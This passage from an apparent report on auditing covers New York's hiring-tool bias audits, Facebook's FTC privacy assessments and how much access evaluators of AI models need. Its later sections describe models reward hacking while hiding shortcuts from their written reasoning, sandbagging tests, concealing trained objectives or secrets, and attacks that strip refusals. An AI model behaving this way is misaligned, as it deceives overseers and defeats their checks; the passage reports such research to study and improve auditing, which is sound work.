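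Findings about one setup may not apply to another. The 2025 Copilot update covers one paid education licence, and a hospital might have different settings and far more sensitive files. IBD warned municipalities that Copilot can search documents to which an organisation has failed to restrict access, and only the organisation can check its own restrictions. Some public bodies have used the central report to decide for themselves. Privacy-Web's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* (2025) reports that Amsterdam decided not to start a planned Copilot pilot. Denmark's government did its own assessment, and the second version, Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), is 245 pages long.

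Such a report probably does not exist for the hiring tool, because few public bodies have bought it. The hospital may have more influence over the small software company that sells the tool than over Microsoft, since losing one hospital could hurt a company that size. The hospital could make the purchase conditional on a test account and a full reply to an access request. The model's owner would hardly notice losing the hospital's business, so the hospital would have to rely on the software company to get answers from the owner.

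## Audits that rely on the audited company's data

The Dutch testers recorded Microsoft's and Google's traffic themselves, so the suppliers couldn't choose what the testers saw. Other auditors work from data that the audited company provides. New York City's Local Law 144 has produced more than a hundred public audits of this kind, and a US regulator has relied on similar checks of Facebook's privacy controls since 2013.

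New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. The law binds employers and recruitment agencies, but not the vendors that build most hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool is in scope if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. One employer may therefore need an audit for a tool that another can use without one.

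### What the auditor calculates

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage, the impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's higher rate, or 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Auditors also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, such as Hispanic women.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can keep using it after publishing the figures. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers for employers, confirms this. Other laws still ban discrimination, and US federal agencies generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of a problem, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, so employers have a reason to want a higher one.

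Many tools give scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample. Employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the published audit would still show a ratio of 1, although the ratio for getting an interview is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43.

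In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because they knew of no central public list. They found 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job, in 44 reports. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had an audit. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of the same companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law's scope, so these figures don't show that 96 per cent are breaking the law.

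In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, and those for small groups can vary widely by chance, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

In 54 per cent of the audits, there was a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Some auditors had used a different group for comparison, which can change the result a great deal. For example, if three groups have rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the third group's ratio is 0.67 relative to the first group but 0.80 relative to the second.

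### Applicants whose sex nobody recorded

Suppose the tool in the first example also rejected 20 applicants who hadn't stated their sex. Under the city's rules, the auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports how many there were. The published ratio stays at 0.80, but the ratio for all 220 applicants depends on the sex of those 20.

| The 20 rejected applicants | Men's rate | Women's rate | Ratio for women |
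|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/120 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 11 women, 9 men | 50/109 = 0.46 | 40/111 = 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 10 women, 10 men | 50/110 = 0.45 | 40/110 = 0.36 | 0.80 |
| All men | 50/120 = 0.42 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.96 |

The auditor can conclude that the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.80 among applicants whose sex is known, and between 0.67 and 0.96 among all applicants. The auditor can't conclude whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule, because the ratio is below 0.8 if 11 or more of the 20 applicants whose sex is unknown were women.

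Even complete records wouldn't settle whether the tool is biased. If men and women were equally likely to be selected, a gap of ten or more selections would still occur by chance about one time in six with groups of this size.

DCWP doesn't allow auditors to guess missing data, for example by inferring sex from first names. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved with the law and heard that guessing continues anyway. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is split roughly that way. In the example, the same assumption about the 20 missing applicants would give 0.80 again, so the auditor would seem to have confirmed the published figure without learning anything about those applicants.

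Gerchick and colleagues calculate a range instead, much as a Canadian department could for the unknown answers on its form. Take a group with *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and suppose that *x* applicants have no recorded group. The group's selection rate must then satisfy:

s / (a + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The women's selection rate in the example is between 40/120 and 60/120. Gerchick and colleagues keep the other group's rate fixed at 0.50, so the ratio is between 0.67 and 1.00. The ratio is 1.00 if all 20 were women and the tool selected them all. The auditor in the example knows that the tool rejected all 20, but the law doesn't require a published audit to include the selection rate of people whose sex or race is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring this. It should take little work, since the employer already knows whom the tool selected,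 and it would let readers narrow the range.

In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Of the ratios with enough information to calculate a range, 70 per cent had a lower end below 0.8.

That figure is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. They doubt that assumption too, since people who decline to state their race may differ from people who state it. Both percentages are high enough that a published ratio above 0.8 is weak reassurance when many applicants are missing, though neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

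### Whose applicants are in the sample

An auditor also needs to know where the recorded applicants came from. DCWP lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, even if they are hiring for different jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a serious problem at one of them. Suppose a bank and a chain of shops use the same tool. At the bank, it selects 2,250 of 4,500 men and 2,160 of 4,500 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.96. At the shops, it selects 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.60. The pooled rates are 0.50 for men (2,500 of 5,000) and 0.46 for women (2,310 of 5,000), a ratio of 0.92. The shops could publish that figure and comply with the law.

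Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Audits posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington all covered tools from the vendor HireVue, and seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be because data was pooled across employers, which the law allows. But an applicant to one of these companies couldn't learn from the audit how the tool treats that company's own applicants.

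If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no standards. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data, 75 per cent used records of real applicants, and the researchers couldn't identify the source in the rest. One audit that used test data generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In a large sample, random scores give ratios close to 1 however biased the tool is, so the result contains no information about the tool. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. A third, also based only on test data, presented its results on a dashboard where everything was green.

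Real data can also mislead if someone selects it to get a favorable result. An employer may limit the data to one region or period, and the audit should then explain why. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The employer or vendor could do the same before giving the auditor the data, and the auditor would then calculate the ratio correctly, but from unrepresentative data.

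Several auditors had trouble getting any data from vendors. The law imposes duties on employers but gives neither them nor their auditors a right to the vendor's records. Non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors also made the data harder to get. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Some initially reluctant clients gave full access once early results showed a problem.

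These accounts come from people who sell audits and might benefit from stronger rules. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and many of those they approached did not take part. The complaints are still credible because the auditors were admitting weaknesses in their own product.

If the software company in the hospital's case also sold its tool in New York, the hospital could read a bias audit of the tool for free. The audit might show a large gap between men and women, which would be worth following up. But it would probably combine applicants for many kinds of job at American employers, and it wouldn't need to cover age or career breaks.

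### Employers that publish nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 of them and notices about the use of a tool from 13. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of lower-paid workers.

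Only 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit, but the other 95 per cent weren't necessarily breaking the law. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or has an audit it hasn't posted. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". As with Canada's AI register, nobody knows how many systems the duty applies to, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate.

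The employers' answers didn't resolve the question. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs in order to comply. Without an audit, nobody can tell whether that protected applicants from a biased tool or deprived them of a fair one.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths line. This is consistent with the later finding that about half of audits had at least one low ratio, since a single low ratio puts an audit in that group. In interviews, however, auditors said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths line. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit.

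Wright and colleagues found one employer that had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, and it didn't answer their questions. The researchers can't prove that employers hide bad results, but employers have a financial reason to do so. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a poor audit might reasonably decide that the fine is the smaller risk, especially if it doesn't expect to be fined.

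Employers had little reason to expect enforcement of New York City's law on automated hiring tools. When Gerchick and colleagues finished their paper in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, summarises the findings. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. DCWP had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

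Both teams reviewed the same published audits, so lack of access can't explain that difference. DCWP had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. A demonstration would at least let the department see a tool working instead of relying on the auditor's table. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

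### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, ordered Facebook to run a privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years. The Daily Herald reports that Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, although the order required the FTC to approve the choice.

According to *FOIA Cases* by EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the assessments, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data from as many as 87 million Facebook users from 2014 to 2016. PwC's second and third assessments covered that whole period, running from February 2013 to February 2017. Yet MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC found in all three of its assessments that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable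 assurance".

Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) points out that Facebook learned in 2015, during the period the third assessment covered, that an app developer had sold users' data to Cambridge Analytica. *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018), a wire story in Black America Web, adds that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC.

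The audit method made such an omission hard to catch. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Gray explains that Facebook and Google both chose a type of audit called an attestation. The company's managers first write statements about its privacy programme, known as management assertions, and choose the criteria for judging it. The assessor then looks for evidence that the company does what the statements describe, and certifies the result. Gray, who had worked at the FTC, calls this potentially circular. She quotes a security expert who compares a similar certification to an athlete designing the high-jump bar and then getting a certificate for clearing it.

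In letters to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described a programme with nine assertions and 61 controls, the procedures meant to make the assertions true. PwC tested the controls, but "testing" can involve very different amounts of work. To test a rule on passwords, an assessor could read the rule, ask staff whether they follow it, or try to create an account with a weak password. Only the last shows whether the rule works. MLex reports that written policies often counted as evidence in these assessments. The public versions are so heavily redacted that outsiders can't tell how often PwC went further.

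Facebook (2013) told the FTC that PwC's first assessment involved fifteen weeks on site and more than 65 in-person meetings. PwC probably learned a good deal about how Facebook worked, but it was measuring the company against criteria that Facebook had chosen. In 2015, the FTC asked how the assessment had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought. PwC replied that it had left out those still operating independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. It addressed the reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on to the FTC.

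The verdict may have been correct in a narrow sense. Facebook had settings that let people restrict what apps could learn about them, although these were hard to find. An assessor who checks only that a setting exists and works can truthfully report an effective control without learning whether users knew about the setting or what an app's developer did with the data it received.

Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer who had represented Google before the FTC, defends this kind of assessment in Axios' *Privacy smokescreen* (2019). He argues that companies take the process seriously because failure can lead to firings and prosecutions, and that nobody could regularly conduct formal audits of dozens of products. He is right about the scale of the job, but an assessor could still properly audit a few of the riskiest products each time, such as the system that gave outside apps access to users' data.

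PwC did give at least one warning. MLex reports that its first assessment included a caveat about phone and other device makers, some of whom could retrieve information about users' friends even when those friends believed they had blocked sharing. The FTC received the assessment in 2013, so if it missed the problem, PwC was not solely responsible.

In 2019, Facebook agreed to a new 20-year order that still required outside assessments by an assessor the FTC approved. Protti (2021), then Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, writes in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the assessor's report must identify any gaps in Facebook's privacy programme. Facebook sent the first report to the FTC, the Department of Justice and an independent privacy committee of its board.

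The first assessor under the new order was Protiviti, a consulting firm, whose 230-page report of 2021 covered six months. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that Protiviti recognised substantial investment by the company but concluded that "substantial additional work is required". PwC had earlier given three favourable verdicts. The duty to identify gaps may have contributed to the less favourable conclusion, but Facebook was also building a larger programme under a stricter order, and a programme that has run for six months is likely to have gaps. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the released version leaves out the full explanation, so the public can't judge how serious the gaps were.

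### Independence without access

New York's law defines independence fairly strictly. An auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But these conditions don't give the auditor any access. An auditor can meet them all and honestly calculate a ratio from a spreadsheet the employer prepared, without ever seeing the tool. The published audits typically didn't state how much access the auditor had.

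An independent auditor is more willing to report a bad result, but can find one only with enough access to the company. Anil Jain, the expert witness in the Bridges case, had no reason to protect the face recognition company, but he couldn't comment on bias without access to its training data. PwC, by contrast, had weeks of access to Facebook's offices and staff, but it was less independent because Facebook had selected it and was its client.

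People in the New York market disagree about what makes an audit independent. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had their audits done in-house and counted another department as independent. Other auditors sold advice to the companies they audited, which some interviewees considered normal and others thought incompatible with auditing. US law bans auditors of public companies' accounts from selling certain other services to the same client. One auditor defended working closely with clients, saying it improved their record-keeping and therefore the audit. The trade-off is that an auditor who gets better data this way may also be less willing to offend the client.

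Lawmakers can improve auditors' independence and their access separately. Gray suggests that assessors report directly to the FTC, which would make them more independent but wouldn't by itself give them more access to the company's systems. Gerchick and colleagues recommend considering "de facto white-box" access in future laws, which would let auditors choose their own tests. Auditors would still need real applicants' records to find out what the tool had done at a particular employer.

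### When the company can't trace its own data

Giving auditors more access helps only if the company has the information they need. Gray found no sign in the redacted assessments that Facebook or Google had mapped where personal data goes, inside or outside the company. She considers such a map a central part of a privacy audit, because without one it is practically impossible to tell whether data has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

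A leaked document suggests that Facebook would have struggled to map how data moved through its systems. Privacy engineers in its advertising and business division wrote the document in 2021, and the news site Motherboard published it in April 2022, after retyping it to protect its source. Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data* reports that the engineers wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data". They couldn't confidently give regulators the promises they expected, such as that the company would not use a particular kind of data for a particular purpose. FlowingData (2022) describes this as a problem of data lineage, the ability to follow data through a company's systems.

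IAPP's *Leaked document suggests difficulty of controlling collected user data* quotes a Facebook spokesperson who called it "simply inaccurate to conclude" from the leaked document that the company couldn't comply with privacy rules. The document describes the view of one group of engineers, and a company can obey many rules without being able to trace every piece of data. But these engineers worked on the systems and were writing for colleagues, so their account deserves more weight than a public statement.

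Facebook may not be unusual. Diamantis, Sun and Nithyanand argue in *Information About Data* that privacy enforcement often rests on the false premise that companies know their own data practices. Knowledge tends to stay within the team that needs it, and there may be no written record that other teams can understand. A manager who signs an assertion about the whole company may sincerely believe it and still be wrong, and an assessor who interviews that manager will hear the same mistake.

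An assessor could instead follow one kind of data through the systems. The released part of Protiviti's report describes new procedures to stop Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising when people had provided them only to secure their accounts. The engineers said they couldn't confidently make this kind of promise. To check it, an assessor could create test accounts, give each a new phone number for security only, and search the advertising systems for those numbers. Finding one would show that the promise was false, even if the managers believed it. If the search found none, the assessor could vouch only for the systems searched, and would need the engineers' help to identify others that might hold a copy.

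## What more access lets evaluators of AI models find

Unlike an assessor searching Facebook's systems for a planted phone number, evaluators of AI models often don't know what to look for, because a model can have faults that nobody has thought to test for. Researchers disagree about how much access it takes to find them. Some have begun to measure this by training a fault into a model and checking whether evaluators who haven't been told what it is can find it. Nobody can check a DPIA this way, because there is no complete list of the harms a real hiring tool causes.

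### Testing with questions and answers

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because documents can't establish how a system behaves. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the training method and even the starting weights. An auditor could read everything the software company has written about its hiring tool and still not know how the tool ranks a nurse with a career break, but could find out by sending it the nurse's CV.

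Black-box tests have practical advantages too. The supplier reveals little about its technology, the auditor can try cases that haven't come up yet, and the same test still works after the supplier replaces the model.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test of a presumption, much like a legal one. In the hospital's test with 100 pairs of CVs, the CV with the career break should lose about 50 times if the break makes no difference. If it loses 65 times, a presumption of fairness is hard to defend, because luck alone would produce 65 or more losses less than once in 500 audits. If it loses 55 times, the presumption stands, since luck would produce at least that many losses 18 per cent of the time. But if the supplier had to prove that its tool was fair, 55 losses would hardly be enough. Sending 1,000 pairs would give a clearer result, since luck would produce 550 or more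 losses less than once in 1,000 audits.

Extra queries help an auditor measure how unequally a system treats two groups more than extra access does. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, to treat two groups unequally to varying degrees. An automated auditor then estimated the gap between the groups from 4 to 100 queries. More queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own model was large enough to use them. Access to the classifier's internal calculations cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between the groups' average outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. New York's auditors would therefore probably gain more from complete applicant records than from the hiring tools' weights.

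*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that estimated language models' bias with about a tenth of the queries that simpler sampling needed. The method uses a stand-in model to choose the next query, and works best when the stand-in resembles the real system. Knowing the system's general design can therefore help even an auditor who can only send queries.

However, Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A dishonest supplier could also answer an auditor's query with the system's response to a different input.

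Cen, Goyal and their colleagues later tested whether an auditor would notice such a swap. They trained another 1,500 classifiers and replaced some responses with plausible ones to other inputs. They scored the auditor by how often it rated a swapped response as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. An auditor that saw only the classifiers' predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries it sent. Its average score rose to about 0.58 when it could see the number behind each prediction, and to about 0.69 when it could see all the internal layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. These were toy systems with five input values each, but a hospital that tests its supplier's tool through the supplier's own test account has the same problem of detecting swapped responses.

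### Probabilities and written reasoning

Grey-box access makes it easier to search for faults. Suppose the hiring tool gives an applicant 7 out of 10 both before and after a small change to the CV. A black-box evaluator sees no effect. A grey-box evaluator, who also sees the probabilities, might notice that the change raised the probability of a 4 from 45 to 47 per cent, and could keep making similar changes until the mark dropped. Casper and colleagues regard many such methods as inefficient versions of white-box ones, since an evaluator with the weights can calculate directly which changes matter.

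Written reasoning is more convenient because anyone can read it. It sometimes shows a shortcut that isn't visible in the final answer, such as writing a program to pass its tests without doing the task. Developers call this reward hacking, which means the model earns a high score in training without doing what they wanted. But penalising a model for mentioning its shortcuts can make its reasoning look better while its behaviour gets worse.

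*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. It gives this as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes there. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording about such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

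Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the signs of them, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46. An evaluator who counted only the wording about shortcuts would have reported a large improvement, although the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

The penalty probably caused the change in wording, because the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate in a comparable run where its reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the figures don't estimate how often Gemini conceals shortcuts. They do show that an evaluator needs to know what the developer rewarded and penalised before trusting a model's reasoning, which may contain no trace of either.

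Evaluators may also lack the right test when a model comes out. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

### Weights and activations

Casper and colleagues' main argument for white-box access is that queries can prove a model has a fault but can't rule one out. In their example, an auditor checks whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a small program, called a probe, to guess from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no probe can do better than chance, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't easily pander to them.

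If a probe can detect an applicant's sex from a hiring model's activations, the model has that information but may not use it to rank applicants. To find out, the auditor would have to change that information in the activations and see whether the ranking changes.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a way to do this. A steering vector is a set of numbers that an auditor adds to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken one concept. In the hospital's case, the auditor could leave the CV unchanged and adjust how strongly the model represents the applicant as a woman. The method often indicated substantial bias where a standard black-box test had found little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, so an auditor who knew which queries to send could have found it with queries alone.

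Evaluators with access to a model's gradients can use them to search directly for inputs that make it misbehave. Black-box evaluators can get some of the same benefit by running the search on a model with public weights and trying the results on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

Fine-tuning access is harder to replace. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo much of that training. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can therefore find out what someone could do with a stolen copy.

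An evaluator doesn't always need access to the whole model. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies told by four language models with public weights. The lies were wrong answers to true-or-false questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly. Access to the layer closest to the output raised the average score by 0.13 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe given one layer and 100 conversations scored 0.92, slightly more than one given 3,000 conversations but no layers (0.90). A probe given both the layer and 3,000 conversations scored 0.98. A developer reluctant to open up the whole model could offer that single layer, at least for this task.

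### Training data, code and staff

With outside-the-box access, evaluators can learn why a model behaves as it does and whether the developer took reasonable care. In an example from Cen and Alur, a formula that Facebook used around 2017 to rank posts in users' feeds gave an emoji reaction five times as much weight as a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula in 2017 could have asked why an angry reaction counted as much as five likes, but would still have needed access to the finished system to measure how much more misinformation people saw.

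Evaluators with access to training data can find faults that no evaluator would think to look for in the outputs. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful material and child abuse content in widely used training sets. The developer's internal test results show outside evaluators what it has already tried, so they can spend their time on something else. Access to its code can also save them the weeks it may take to set up fine-tuning properly from scratch.

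### Where the two arguments agree

Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient. It can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and courts often need to know both. Casper and colleagues don't propose replacing queries, since anyone with the weights can also send them. Both groups of researchers would consider an audit based only on documents inadequate for judging what a model does.

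Cen and Alur would start with black-box access and add more when a statistical test needs it, because wider access risks exposing trade secrets and private data. Casper and colleagues say that rigorous audits need deeper access, and that technical, physical and legal safeguards can limit leaks. The experiments support starting with black-box access when the auditor is measuring the gap between two groups' selection rates. But Cen and Alur's approach assumes that the auditor can specify the test in advance, which is difficult when nobody knows what the fault is.

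Casper and colleagues also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, which the published New York audits typically left out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show this at a glance, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so even an auditor with generous access today can't rule out that the company has deceived them.

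### Searching for hidden behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an auditing game. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, reward hacking, and to conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not.

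The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams are too few to prove it. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as inexperience, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had two extra kinds of access, to the weights and to the training data, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference.

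People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, therefore gave the investigation to an AI agent that they could run repeatedly. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

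| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, from many varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's side of a conversation, from many varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Target finishes an answer begun for it, from many varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering vectors meant to make the target more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

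The three best tools needed no access to the target model's internals. Each used a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts. When the evaluating agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have made the target model continue plain text, it never tried.

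White-box tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that the researchers had trained more thoroughly not to confess, these tools made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone. White-box tools were still useful in some cases. In one set of 16 runs, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation only once using chat. It found the bias eight times with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics, which pointed it towards AI policy, but 15 times with each of two black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers.

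An earlier comparison had a similar result. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but, when asked, denied knowing the user's sex. White-box tools consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but black-box techniques helped more in all three settings the researchers tried.

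Neither study supports limiting evaluators to the product that customers use. Writing the start of a model's answer, or making the model write the user's side of a conversation, requires control over the raw text that goes into the model. The hospital's recruiters don't have this control, and many public interfaces don't offer it. "Black-box" can therefore mean very different amounts of access, so an evaluator's contract should specify which kinds of input are allowed.

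The white-box tools may also become more useful. Their raw output is long and full of irrelevant detail, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of it. The agent they used is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. But real faults could be harder to find than these behaviours, which the researchers implanted with narrow training. Such training may leave clearer internal traces than a fault that develops on its own. On the 14 models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

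### When internal evidence misleads

The steering vectors in the table did harm because they led some models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those confessions. Accurate evidence can also fail to help. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

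Lie detectors based on activations have a related weakness. Goyal and colleagues' probes scored 0.99 with the most data and access, but they had learned only from lies the models had been instructed to tell. On other kinds of lie, the average fell to 0.67. For one kind, where a model changes its answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Adding more layers made this slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. An evaluator who had tested such a probe only on instructed lies would be far too confident in it.

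Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, showed how much false alarms can damage an evaluation. They ran a game in which one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability in tests. Another team had 160 hours of staff time to identify those two by conversing with the models and probing their activations. It caught one sandbagger but missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. Declaring every model honest would have missed both sandbaggers but classified three of the five models correctly, instead of one. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to harmless quirks that the first team had added as distractions.

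The evaluators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. One team of evaluators and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate. The first team was also trying to fool the evaluators, as a dishonest developer might, and faults that arise by accident may be easier to detect.

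Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training a model on one correct answer from the test was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. Some honest models also improved, so the evaluators couldn't use improvement to tell which models had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to tell them apart, but does need permission to train the model.

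## What outside evaluators of frontier models are given

Outside evaluators rarely get permission to train a model or see its internals. Brundage and colleagues reviewed how outsiders were assessing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Developers gave a few evaluators early or privileged access, though it was usually still black-box. In a few pilots, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also saw models' written reasoning or internal documents.

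Developers chose whether to take part, whom to invite and how much to tell the public. A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, sometimes mentions outside evaluators without naming them and often omits their methods.

### What METR gets

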